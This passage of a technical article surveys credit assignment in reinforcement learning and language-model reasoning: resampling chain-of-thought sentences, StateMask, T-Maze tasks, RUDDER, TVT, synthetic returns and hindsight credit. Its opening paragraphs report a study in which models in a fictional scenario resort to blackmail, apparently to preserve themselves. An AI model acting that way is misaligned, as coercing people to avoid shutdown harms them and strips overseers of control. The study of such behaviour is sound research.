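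Regenerating all the later text removes that backup, but the model may then write the missing idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by cutting the text wherever the idea reappears and regenerating from there. They call the number of cuts needed to remove an idea its resilience. They tested four models in a fictional scenario where a model may resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve itself. From each model, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail.

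Sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after roughly one to four cuts. Removing them changed the outcome by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no decision at even odds. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. When Macar and colleagues used the simpler measure, which ignores later repeats, all types of sentence seemed to matter about equally.

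But their stricter measure no longer estimates the contrast that Zhang defines, because it keeps only the rollouts in which the idea never returns and so selects them partly by what happened after the change. A rollout may lack a blackmail plan because the model found another solution for an unrelated reason, and the measure would then credit that solution to the removal of the original sentence. The simple contrast instead measures what the sentence changed given that the model was free to bring the idea back.

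The measured effect also depends on the choice of replacement. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought usually changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model did not visibly react to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of its own. An experimenter who used only handwritten alternatives might conclude that this part of the reasoning had little effect.

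Some influences are too gradual to find by testing one sentence at a time. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The wrong answer usually became steadily more likely as they copied more text, and no single sentence was responsible. If a hundred sentences each add half a percentage point, none comes close to a threshold of 0.1, though together they decide the answer.

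Much of a chain of thought may have no influence on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of each answer at the end of every reasoning step. They found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the remaining steps don't change its probability. Like forcing an early answer, this method can miss a plan whose benefit comes later, but it takes much less compute than generating rollouts.

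### Finding critical steps in games

In a computer game, we can test a step by replacing the agent's action with a random one. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, to find the steps where this does no harm. At each step, the mask receives the current state and either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. It is trained to keep the average return as close as possible to the original, with a bonus for replacing more actions. Without the bonus, it could succeed by never replacing any. In the example with the key, a trained mask should randomise the agent's actions among the apples but not its choice to take the key.

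Cheng and colleagues tried this on 10 games, including Pong, Connect 4 and StarCraft II. Over 500 rounds of each game, the mask changed the average return by a mean of about 5% across the games, and by 15% at worst. In Pong, it marked the steps when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle as critical and the steps when it was moving away as unimportant. They then replayed 500 recorded games up to the stretch that the mask rated most critical, made the agent act randomly during that stretch, and let it finish the game. This changed the reward more than randomising the agent's actions in the stretches that three other methods selected. Two of those methods used value estimates, which Cheng and colleagues say tend to differ too little between steps to identify critical moments.

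The mask is useful for finding an agent's weak points, and *RICE* (2024) uses it to improve agents whose training has stalled. But both the mask's training and the test compare the agent's actions only with random ones, so they find only moments when acting randomly hurts the result. Any good Pong player has to move correctly as the ball arrives, so identifying that moment as critical doesn't show that this agent's choice was better than a sensible alternative.

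The mask also evaluates steps together. If either of two keys opens the door, the mask can randomise one pickup as long as it leaves the other unchanged, and its objective doesn't determine which. Cheng and colleagues also point out that randomising a good action and a bad one in the same game can leave the total reward unchanged, so the mask may overlook both.

### Environments that cannot go back

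Games and text are unusually easy to rewind, but a language model that edits files, runs programs and visits websites makes changes that restoring the conversation does not undo. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes starting again and repeating a coding agent's saved actions, which rebuilds the code, the conversation and the tool outputs without a saved copy of the whole system. This works as long as each command has the same result the second time. If a program uses the current time or downloads a page that has since changed, the new branch starts from a different state. Zhang therefore recommends that researchers report exactly what they restored and repeat identical branches to measure how much the results vary.

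Cheng and colleagues suggest using a simulator when random actions would be too dangerous in the real environment. The resulting credit is correct for the simulator, but whether it holds in reality depends on how well the simulator reproduces the consequences of actions, including ones the real agent never tried.

If the agent will face the same kind of decision many times, we can measure credit without rewinding. We can toss a coin at the start of each new run to decide whether the agent takes the key, then compare the average returns of the two groups. The toss doesn't depend on the lock or the metal detector, so the hidden facts that made the log useless balance out between the groups. This experiment measures the key's average credit over all the situations in which the agent finds it. It can't measure the credit for a particular decision that the agent will never face again in the same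 circumstances, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file.

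## Does solving a delayed-reward task show correct credit?

Measuring credit with rollouts takes a lot of computation, so researchers more often test it indirectly. They build a task in which an early action determines a later reward, train an agent on it, and check whether the agent learns to take that action. For example, the agent may need to pick up a key early on to get a reward at a door later. If the trained agent fetches the key every time, they conclude that training linked the key to the reward.

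Pignatelli and colleagues caution that a higher return can also come from better exploration, better optimisation, a better internal representation of the task, or luck. They think it is generally safe to attribute an improvement to credit assignment only if the two algorithms differ only in how they assign credit and the gain is statistically significant. They also consider success rates more precise than average returns. In the usual version of Key-to-Door, the apples carry small rewards, so an agent can raise its return by picking more apples without opening the door.

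### Tasks with a late reward

The umbrella task, from the bsuite collection of small diagnostic tests for reinforcement learning, is one of the simplest delayed-reward tasks. The agent's first action decides whether it carries an umbrella, and the reward at the end depends on that choice. Its later actions change nothing, and in the meantime it receives random rewards unrelated to what it does. The agent can see its current situation in full, so it doesn't have to remember anything.

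Key-to-Door has three phases. The agent can pick up a key in the first, collects apples in the second, and walks to a door in the third, where it gets the final reward only if it has the key. In Delayed Catch, the agent tries to catch a series of falling balls and gets the reward for all its catches only at the end. Many actions in this task deserve credit, whereas a single early choice decides the outcome in the umbrella task.

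A T-Maze is a long corridor that ends in a junction with two goals. A cell near the start shows which goal is correct, and the agent has to turn towards it at the junction. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) built two versions to separate the ability to remember an observation from the ability to credit an action. They had analysed about 30 existing task set-ups and found that many of those meant to test one ability also required the other.

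### Memory length and credit assignment length

To compare tasks, Ni and colleagues define how far back an agent must remember and how far ahead its actions take effect. They start with what it takes to predict the next reward. The reward memory length is the smallest *n* for which the last *n* observations predict the reward as well as the full history does:

E[ reward | full history, action ] = E[ reward | last *n* observations, action ].

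The equation must hold at every step and for every history. They define a transition memory length in the same way, for predicting the next observation. A policy also has a memory length, which is how far back its choice of action actually depends on what it saw, and so does its value function. Ni and colleagues prove that, for an optimal policy that relies on as little memory as possible,

policy memory length ≤ value memory length ≤ the larger of the reward and transition memory lengths.

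The last quantity is often the easiest to work out from a task's rules, so they use it as an upper limit on the memory an agent needs.

Credit assignment length looks forward instead. Let G_n(h, a) be the expected reward over the next *n* steps if the agent takes action *a* after history *h* and then follows its policy. Call an action greedy if it has the highest expected return over the whole remaining trajectory. The credit assignment length of that history is the smallest *n* for which some greedy action *a\** satisfies

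G_n(h, a\*) > G_n(h, a′) for every non-greedy action a′.

A policy's credit assignment length is the largest credit assignment length at any history the policy can visit. A task's credit assignment length is the smallest among its optimal policies.

In our example, where the fifty steps of apples are worth nothing, taking the key and leaving it bring the same reward until the agent reaches the door. There, the expected reward is 0.80 with the key and 0.10 without it. The credit assignment length is 52, counting the pickup and the door. This length depends on when the better action starts to bring more reward, not on how much more it brings. If the designer added a reward of 0.001 for touching the key, the length would drop to 1, although almost all of the key's benefit would still come at the door.

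The length also depends on what the agent does later. If it never turns the key in the lock, taking the key and leaving it are equally good, so both count as greedy and the length for that choice is 1. Ni and colleagues avoid this problem by using optimal policies to define a task's length.

| Task | Memory needed to act well | Memory needed to predict rewards and observations | Credit assignment length |
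|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 | Whole episode |
| Key-to-Door | Short | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Delayed Catch | 1 | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Passive T-Maze | Whole episode | Whole episode | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | Whole episode | Whole episode | Whole episode |

The two memory columns can differ because a critic can need a long memory in a task where the policy needs almost none. In Delayed Catch, the agent can catch the next ball by looking only at the current screen, but it would have to count every ball it had caught so far to predict the final reward.

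### Moving one cell

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the informative cell. An episode lasts T steps, and the agent needs T − 1 of them to reach the junction and one to turn. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal. If it falls behind a pace of one cell per step, it loses 1/(T − 1) at every step until the last.

A wrong move in the corridor brings an immediate penalty, and the correct turn at the junction brings an immediate reward, so the credit assignment length is 1. The only long-range requirement is memory, because the correct turn depends on the first observation. An agent that remembers it can earn 1.0, while one without memory has to guess and earns 0.5 on average.

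In the Active T-Maze, the informative cell lies one step to the left of the start. The best policy is to step left, look, and then walk right to the junction. The first move has no penalty, and the later penalties allow exactly enough time for the detour, so an agent that skips the cell and walks right gets the same rewards in the corridor as one that looks. Their expected rewards differ only at the last step, where they are 1.0 for the agent that looked and 0.5 for the other. Moving the cell one step therefore changes the credit assignment length from 1 to T, while the memory length is T in both mazes.

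This is a good comparison because the corridor, the penalties and the turn are nearly the same. In the Active T-Maze, however, the agent has to learn both to look at the cue and to use it, and these depend on each other. Stepping left to see the cue has a contrast of 0.5 with stepping right only if the agent uses the cue at the junction. Until it does, the contrast is zero, and an accurate critic would show no benefit from looking.

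### Where Transformers stopped working

Ni and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of network, LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM reads observations one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can refer directly to any earlier observation within its context, the stretch of history it can process at once. Their Transformer used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, but they trained it from scratch on the mazes, with the full episode as context. They tried 1, 2 and 4 layers, ran each setting with 10 random seeds, and trained until performance stopped improving, for at most 10 million steps.

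The Transformer agents solved the Passive T-Maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than guessing without memory. Both kinds of agent failed the Active T-Maze at 250 steps and struggled with Key-to-Door at the same length. For Key-to-Door, Ni and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and gave the agents images instead of simple observations.

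Transformers had an advantage at medium lengths of around 100 steps. Adding layers to them helped up to a credit assignment length of about 100 in the Active T-Maze and 120 in Key-to-Door, but not at long range, and agents with 4 layers did no better than those with 2. Extra layers made little difference for the LSTM agents.

The Transformer result is more useful. The LSTM agents could not remember a cue for 250 steps even in the Passive T-Maze, so their failure in the Active T-Maze is weak evidence about credit assignment. The Transformers could remember it for 1,500 steps, and Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck. They rule out poor exploration because the agents earned returns above zero in the Active T-Maze, so they must have reached the junction.

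Agents can also earn high returns without succeeding in Passive Visual Match, where they see a colour, collect apples, and then choose the matching colour from three. When the Transformer agents had to remember the colour for more than 120 steps, they succeeded about a third of the time, as an agent without memory would. They still earned much higher returns than the LSTM agents because they collected more apples.

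### Other causes of the same failure

An agent that reaches the junction may rarely have visited the informative cell first. We can estimate how often agents did both from the settings Ni and colleagues report. Their agents explored by taking random actions, at a rate that fell over the first tenth of training to 1/T per step, or once in 500 steps in the 500-step maze. Training in that maze lasted 4,000 episodes. If an agent had come to prefer stepping right at the start of each episode, it would step left by chance once in 2,000 episodes, because a quarter of random actions go left. That gives about 1.8 visits in the 3,600 episodes after the exploration rate stopped falling. A later random move in a wrong direction would spoil about 53% of those visits, leaving fewer than one clean example of what the cue is for.

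This estimate applies only to agents that had settled on a first move other than left. An agent that happened to prefer stepping left would see the cue in almost every episode. But the corridor rewards walking right in all the other cells, and a network may well generalize this to the first cell. Exploration therefore remains a plausible cause of the failure.

Discounting is another. Ni and colleagues define both mazes without it, but they list a discount factor of 0.99 for all their experiments. The benefit of looking in the Active T-Maze is 0.5 and comes at the last step, so with this factor it shrinks to

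- 0.185 in a 100-step maze,
- 0.041 in a 250-step maze,
- 0.0033 in a 500-step maze.

Discounting has little effect in the Passive T-Maze. The maze's penalties begin immediately and continue, so a mistake on the first step of a 1,500-step maze still lowers the discounted return by about 0.067, twenty times the benefit of looking in the 500-step Active T-Maze. The choice at the junction is rewarded at once, so discounting doesn't affect it. Some of the gap between the two mazes could therefore reflect the discounted objective the designers gave the agents. Repeating the Active T-Maze with a discount factor of 0.999 would help settle this, because looking would then be worth about 0.30 even at 500 steps.

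Lengthening the delay also tends to add noise. In Passive Visual Match, Ni and colleagues found that a longer apple phase contained more apples, so the final bonus made up a smaller share of the total reward. They also increased the delay in Key-to-Door by lengthening its apple phase. If this added apples too, an agent that fails at 250 steps may have been unable to detect the key's effect among the apple rewards, and might succeed with the same delay in an empty room. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their credit assignment length does not account for this noise.

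Training may also fail to find a solution that the network can represent. In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) trained Transformers to copy an expert's actions in tasks that require memory. The expert's actions provide the correct answer at every step, so the agents don't have to assign credit for a delayed reward. Yet in one task, Mortar Mayhem, they averaged only 20.8% success, because some training runs ended nearly perfect and others close to zero. When Yue and colleagues also trained the network to attend to the observations it needed, the average rose to 99.8%. They attribute the earlier failures to training getting stuck in poor solutions.

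An agent with a poor memory may be right to ignore the cue. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a T-Maze in which the agent has to visit a side room to learn which goal is correct. With perfect memory, the agent visited the room and went straight to the goal. With a 70% chance of losing its memory, it learned to go back and check again. With no memory, it learned to skip the room and guess. Visiting the room would not change that last agent's expected reward (a contrast of zero), so an accurate critic would give the visit no credit. An experimenter who saw only that the agent skipped the room could not tell whether it had assigned credit correctly.

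In the 2023 experiment, delaying the benefit of an action was enough to make training fail in agents that could remember over the same distance. The experiment doesn't identify which part of the training caused the failure. It also doesn't establish a limit for Transformers in general, because Ni and colleagues tested one fairly small architecture with standard learning algorithms and left out methods designed to assign credit over long delays.

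### What later mazes have tested

T-Mazes remained popular in 2025 and 2026, but many newer versions resemble the Passive one. *ELMUR* (2025) uses a T-Maze from Ni and colleagues to test whether a model can retain early cues across long delays. *Memo* (2025) describes a corridor in which the agent can only move forward until it chooses a room at the end. A recurrent version of its network never kept a perfect score for three checkpoints in a row. The paper calls this a credit assignment problem, meaning that the training signal has to travel back through the network to an early memory. That is a different problem from crediting an early action, because the agent's only real choice in this maze comes at the end.

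*Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports success rates of 99.6% to 99.8% in a harder version. The agent sees up to eight symbols, each paired with a direction, and must recall the direction for one of them at the junction. The environment ignores every action before the junction, so the credit assignment length is 1. These are good memory results, but an agent could achieve them and still fail the Active T-Maze.

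Some new mazes involve real navigation. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the best results so far on Memory Maze, in which an agent has to find coloured balls in a set order. An episode can last 4,000 steps, but the agent gets a reward each time it reaches the next ball. Ni and colleagues put the credit assignment length at no more than 225 steps even in the largest maze, because an agent could find the next ball by searching all 15 × 15 cells. An agent that remembers the layout would usually need far fewer. Success in a 4,000-step episode is therefore not evidence that an agent can credit actions over 4,000 steps.

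*Decision Titan* (2026) gives a clear example of an agent failing only because of its memory. It compares a Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded trajectories, with a version that has an added long-term memory. Both have a context of 5 steps, and the cue needed to solve the maze lies 6 steps back. Only the version with the added memory solves it. The ordinary version fails because it no longer has the cue when it needs it, though a researcher who saw only that failure might have blamed the delay before the reward.

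Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, recommend checking for this by comparing the length of the agent's context with the gap between an event and when the agent has to use it. If the gap fits into the context, the task tests only short-term memory, however long the episode is. However, they deliberately treat memory and credit assignment as one ability to connect distant events. An experimenter can use their check to find out what kind of memory a task requires, but not to distinguish the Passive T-Maze from the Active one.

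### Succeeding without correct credit

An agent that averages 1.0 in the Active T-Maze must be stepping left and using the cue, because guessing can't produce that average. But it may have been stepping left before the reward favored that move. Until an agent can use the cue, all four first moves are equally good. If an untrained network's preference among them is arbitrary, about one agent in four will start out stepping left. Such an agent sees the cue in every episode and only has to learn to remember it, as in the Passive T-Maze. Once it does, the reward will reinforce its existing habit of stepping left.

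A task may also allow a shortcut that its designers overlooked. In Repeat First, a memory task in the POPGym benchmark, the agent gets a reward whenever its action matches the first observation of the episode, which can last 831 steps. Ni and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to remember that observation for long, because if its first action was correct, it can keep repeating its previous action. Similarly, if the key always lies on the shortest path to the door, an agent that has only learned to take the shortest path will pick up the key every time.

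Extra rewards can remove the delay. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a set of 3D tasks in which an agent collects keys to open doors. An early version rewarded the agent for each key, but later researchers removed those rewards, so the agent was rewarded only for opening a door. An agent trained on the early version could collect every key without learning anything about doors.

Finally, an agent can succeed through a very large number of tries. Ten million steps amount to 20,000 runs of a 500-step task. With that much data, even a method that reinforces every action in a successful run may eventually favour the key. The finished agent would behave correctly even though most of its updates had credited the wrong actions. To judge the training method, we should therefore look at how many runs it needed as well as whether it succeeded.

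Pignatelli and colleagues suggest a related measure, the smallest share of successful runs from which a method can still learn. A method that can learn when one run in a thousand succeeds learns more from each success than a method that needs one in ten. They consider this minimum an open question for existing methods.

### Delay, weak influence and many paths

To find out why a method struggles, Pignatelli and colleagues recommend separating three properties of a task, which they call depth, density and breadth.

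Depth, the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, can cause difficulty in two ways. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to do something else correctly before the key is useful, while in the umbrella task its later actions don't matter. An agent that fails only in Key-to-Door may be struggling with the later actions. Pignatelli and colleagues mention credit assignment length as one proposed measure of depth, but say researchers have not agreed on how to diagnose delay.

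A task has low density if most actions have little influence on the outcome. This can happen because chance dominates or because only a few decisions matter. One measure is how much we learn about the return, on average, from finding out which action the agent took:

average of KL( returns after this state and action ‖ returns after this state ),

for whichever policy makes this average largest. KL is the same divergence that researchers used to compare a language model's answers with and without a sentence. For our agent that takes the key half the time, finding out whether it took the key provides about 0.40 bits of information about the outcome, and each action among the apples provides none. Averaged over 51 decisions, this is 0.008 bits per decision.

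Pignatelli and colleagues stress that delay and weak influence are different problems, since actions can have frequent and strong effects that all arrive late. But this measure doesn't fully separate them. Extending the apple phase from 50 steps to 500 lowers the average to 0.0008 bits, though the key matters as much as before. To test delay alone, we could make the agent wait without any decisions to make, which leaves the average unchanged. To test weak influence alone, we could keep the delay fixed and bring the door's two success rates closer together.

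Breadth is the number of different paths to the same outcome. When many paths work, an agent can easily find one, so its success is weak evidence that it knows which actions were necessary. If any of ten keys in a room opens the door, an agent may do well by wandering around. An experimenter can check this by removing all but one key, or by blocking the agent's usual path and measuring how quickly it finds another.

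Some small tasks isolate a single difficulty. In bsuite's discounting chain, the agent's first choice leads to a final reward of either 1 or slightly more, after a variable delay. If the larger reward is 1.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent should choose it only if it comes at most nine steps after the smaller one, so an agent that declines to wait twenty extra steps has made no error about credit. In the Triggers tasks, the agent has to activate every trigger on a map before it collects rewards, which are otherwise negative. The map changes each time, and the experimenter knows that activating the triggers deserves the credit.

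### Controls for a convincing test

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) offers a useful model for experiments with a T-Maze. It includes agents without memory, agents with two kinds of memory, and agents that can see the correct direction throughout. The agents without memory show how well guessing can do, while those that always see the direction are a test of whether the rest of the task is learnable.

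The Active T-Maze needs a different version of the last control, because an agent that could always see the direction would have no reason to step left. We could display the direction permanently once the agent has visited the informative cell. The agent would no longer need a long memory, but the benefit of the visit would still come only at the end. This version would have a memory length of 1 and a credit assignment length of T, like the umbrella task. Ni and colleagues classify the umbrella task this way but did not run their agents on it.

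| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent fails because it can't remember | Keep the cue visible after the agent has found it |
| The agent fails because it rarely meets a success | Count the informative runs, or add a fixed share of successful ones to its training data |
| The agent fails because of discounting | Calculate the discounted contrast and retrain with a factor closer to 1 |
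| The agent fails because other rewards are noisy | Keep the delay and remove the other rewards |
| The agent fails because training gets stuck | Report each seed separately, and train the same network to copy correct actions |
| The agent succeeds because of a habit it had anyway | Train other agents with a cue that carries no information |
| The agent succeeds because of a shortcut | Move the key away from the usual path and remove alternative routes |
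| The agent succeeds because of an extra reward | Work out the credit assignment length from the rewards it actually receives |
| The agent succeeds because it had very many tries | Report the number of runs and compare with plain Monte Carlo learning |

The control with an uninformative cue is especially easy to run. If three agents in ten step left when the cell shows a random direction, then three successes in ten with a real cue are no evidence of credit assignment. Averaging over seeds would hide how many agents succeeded, because three perfect agents and seven that guess have an average return of 0.65, which could be mistaken for partial learning.

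An experimenter can also evaluate credit on a fixed set of recorded runs. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as an alternative to the more standard practice of evaluating it during training. It lets the experimenter control what the agent sees and reduces the effect of differences in exploration. But most measures of credit depend on the agent's current policy. If the runs come from an expert that always turns the key in the lock, a critic that correctly gives a beginner no credit for picking up the key would appear to be wrong.

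## Do agents built to assign credit point at the right actions?

Some agents calculate during training how much credit each step deserves, so we can print those values for a single run and see where they are largest. In the key-and-door task, a correct calculation should give high credit to the step where the agent takes the key and almost none to the fifty steps among the apples. Checking these values tests credit assignment more directly than a task score does, because an agent can score well even if much of its credit fell on the wrong steps.

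### Redistributing the return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turn one late reward into many immediate ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect finished trajectories and their returns.
2. Train an LSTM to predict the return of the whole trajectory after every step, from what has happened so far.
3. Give each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
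4. Add a correction at the end, so that the new rewards sum to the original return.
5. Train the agent on the new rewards.

In our example, an exact prediction gives +0.35 to taking the key and +0.20 to the door if it then opens, which match the TD errors of an exact critic. But the network learns by comparing whole trajectories with their final returns, so a success can affect the prediction at the key without first passing back through fifty intermediate estimates.

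Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same however badly the method divides the return, because the new rewards have the same total as the old ones in every trajectory. Bad credit assignment only slows learning. This guarantee is useful to a designer, but it also makes a good final score weak evidence that the method credited the right actions.

Credit assignment can fail through what they call explaining away. If the agent's view at the door shows it holding the key, the network can predict the return from that view alone, without using the pickup. To prevent this, they give the network the differences between successive steps, so the key appears only when the agent takes it. For Atari games, they used the difference between two video frames but also included the current frame, which partly brings the problem back.

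The predictor may also rely on something that accompanies success without causing it. Suppose the agent has to turn the key in the lock, and the training data mixes runs from an early policy, which gathers apples clumsily and never turns the key, with runs from a later policy that does both well. Skilful apple-gathering then predicts success, so the prediction rises while the agent gathers apples. Even an exact predictor can reward a step that changes nothing. Suppose a window in the apple room shows whether the door is open. If an agent without the key looks through it, the agent gets +0.90 one time in ten and −0.10 otherwise. These rewards average to zero, but in the runs where the door is open, looking through the window seems to be the decisive step.

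Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the method can introduce spurious rewards. They chose an LSTM partly to limit these rewards, because its memory, and therefore its prediction, tends to stay constant unless something important happens. A network that predicts the return from each step separately makes a slightly different error each time, and the method counts each change in the error as credit.

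The method was tested on small tasks in which the cause of the outcome was known. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid and only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points at once and earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 at once. The method learned this significantly faster than the alternatives over 100 trials, as measured by the time taken to reach 90% of the best possible return. This measure does not show how much of the 150 points the method credited to the first two moves.

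Across 52 Atari games, with three random seeds per game, the method learned faster than its baseline in 32 and had the higher final score in 29. Both counts are not far from half, though the gains were larger in games with long delays. In the first 120 frames of an episode of Bowling, one of these long-delay games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the method redistributed reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. This is encouraging, but it is one episode, and a person watching the game decided which actions were important. An emulator can restore any frame, so an experimenter could return to those frames, try other actions, and compare the measured difference in outcome with the redistributed reward.

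Later methods divide the return differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that learns a reward for each step by making the rewards add up to the return, and another that gives every step an equal share without identifying the decisive action in a run. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that almost all methods of this kind need an additional learned model, which makes training considerably more complex.

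### Sending value back through memory

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, use the agent's own recall to decide where credit should go. Their agent stores a summary of every step and can look up old entries later. Each lookup has a strength and a set of read weights, which add up to 1 and measure how much each stored step contributed to what the agent retrieved. When the strength crosses a threshold, the algorithm, Temporal Value Transport (TVT), adds a reward to the remembered steps:

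added reward at step t = α × w(t) × V(t′ + 1).

Here t′ is the step of the lookup, w(t) is the read weight on the earlier step, V is the agent's value estimate, and α is a constant, set to 0.9 in one task. TVT skips very recent steps (the last 25 if the discount factor is 0.96) because ordinary learning can handle those.

Suppose our agent reaches the door and puts 90% of its read weight on the moment when it passed the key. If it took the key, its value estimate is 0.80 and that moment gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.648. If it left the key, the estimate is 0.10 and the reward is 0.081. Because both choices get a positive reward, the reward from a single run does not show whether the action helped, and the agent learns from the difference between the two.

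At first the agent picks up the key only by accident. To predict its reward at the door, it learns to look up whether it has the key, and these lookups then trigger added reward for the pickup. Hung and colleagues found that their agent learned Key-to-Door this way, while the agents without TVT failed to collect the key reliably. They also coloured each pixel in the first room by how strongly the value estimate depended on it, and the key stood out. This shows that the sight of the key affected the value estimate, but not which steps received the added reward.

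The evidence is better for Active Visual Match, in which the agent has to find a coloured square, collect apples for 30 seconds and then choose the matching colour. The read weights were highest on the moments when the agent had been facing the square. In 20 episodes, its value estimates in the first room also exceeded the discounted return that followed, as they should if TVT was adding reward there. The experimenters had built the task and knew that seeing the square was necessary, so they could check the agent's credit assignment against a known cause.

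Strictly, though, the weights marked an observation, and the decision that deserved credit was the earlier one to go and look for the square. TVT can reinforce that decision because it came only a few steps before the observation, and ordinary TD learning can pass credit back that far. TVT would work less well if the agent could see the key in its hand throughout the apple room. Any of those fifty steps would then be equally useful to look up, and the reward would go to whatever the agent was doing with the apples.

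Hung and colleagues call TVT a heuristic. Lookups can trigger it even when no distant action matters, and on one of a set of ordinary tasks, the agent did slightly worse with TVT than without it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that TVT, unlike their method, does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

### Attention as a measure of credit

Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate credit separately from the agent. They train a small Transformer on recorded trajectories to predict whether the reward at each step is positive, negative or zero. For each prediction, the Transformer distributes attention weights over the current and earlier steps. An earlier step's credit is the sum of the later rewards that the Transformer predicted correctly, each multiplied by the attention weight the step received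 in that prediction.

If the current state contains enough information to predict the reward, the model can do so without using earlier states. Ferret and colleagues therefore hide part of the current state, for example by showing only the 3 × 3 cells around the agent. They average the resulting credit for each state and use it as a potential φ, adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. By a standard theorem, a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, and they report that agents learn faster with it.

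However, attention shows where the model found information, which may have nothing to do with what the agent did. Ferret and colleagues explain the advantage of a Transformer with a task in which the final reward depends only on a random first observation. The model can predict the reward by attending directly to that observation. No action has any effect in this task, so none deserves credit, but the attention would still fall on the first step.

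A model can also fail to attend to an action because it leaves too little trace in the agent's observations. Ferret and colleagues note that in the 3D task with keys and doors, an agent can pick up a key without looking at it, which makes it hard for the model to tell whether the agent has one.

Because the causes in their Triggers tasks are known, those tasks allow a more rigorous check. A good test would compare attention on the triggers with attention on equally noticeable objects that do nothing. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses a Transformer to divide up the return, in simulated locomotion, and suggests only that attention could "potentially" help identify the important steps. Its main evidence is that the agents learned faster.

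### Learning which states predict a later reward

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, fit a sum to the reward at each step:

reward now ≈ b(current state) + g(current state) × [ c(state 1) + c(state 2) + … ].

The bracket covers all the earlier states in the run. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and switches the bracket on at steps where earlier states affect the reward. Once the three functions fit the data, c(s) estimates how much visiting state s adds to some later reward. Raposo and colleagues call this estimate a synthetic return and remove the delay by adding it to the agent's reward as soon as the agent reaches s.

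They measured these values in several tasks. The simplest is a chain of 17 states in which the agent has 10 moves and gets a reward at the end only if it has visited one particular state. They stopped TD learning from passing anything back across the last transition. Averaged over several million training steps, the synthetic return was large at the required state and close to zero at the others they plotted. In Delayed Catch, it rose at each successful catch and dipped slightly at each miss. In Key-to-Door, it rose when the agent took the key and stayed near zero during 60 steps of apple-gathering, even though the apples also brought rewards.

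These are among the clearest results for any of the designs, because the experimenters knew the cause and the credit landed on it. But the plots for Catch and Key-to-Door cover three episodes each, and nothing in the formula forces the credit to fall there. We can see this by fitting it to our example, with the gate fully open at the door:

| | b at the door | c for taking the key | c for leaving it | c for each apple step with the key |
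|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on the pickup | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit on both choices | 0.45 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Credit spread along the way | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |

All three rows predict 0.80 with the key and 0.10 without it, apart from rounding. The last row is possible if the agent's view shows whether it is carrying the key. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, their method does not determine which of them gets the credit. They also assume that the past matters at only one later state, and they expect the method to do worse where that assumption is false.

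The best-known result in "Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment" is on the Atari game Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end. The agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous best agent. The paper reports the agent's score on Skiing but not which actions received credit. The agent was trained only on synthetic returns, without the game's own rewards, so it could not have learned unless those returns gave it a useful signal. Results also varied widely between seeds.

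Raposo and colleagues also criticise the earlier designs. TVT sends back a whole value estimate and does not learn how much each past step contributed. They say this makes it unsuitable for Delayed Catch, where each catch predicts only part of the final reward. They consider RUDDER more computationally demanding because its LSTM has to process each episode in order.

### Judging an action in hindsight

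A different approach looks back from the outcome and calculates how likely the action was, given how things turned out. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state and the return that followed. Its output is the hindsight probability h(a | s, z), where z is the return. They compare it with the policy's own probability π(a | s):

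credit factor = 1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z).

The factor is zero if the outcome gives no information about the action, positive if the action made the outcome more likely, and negative if the action made it less likely.

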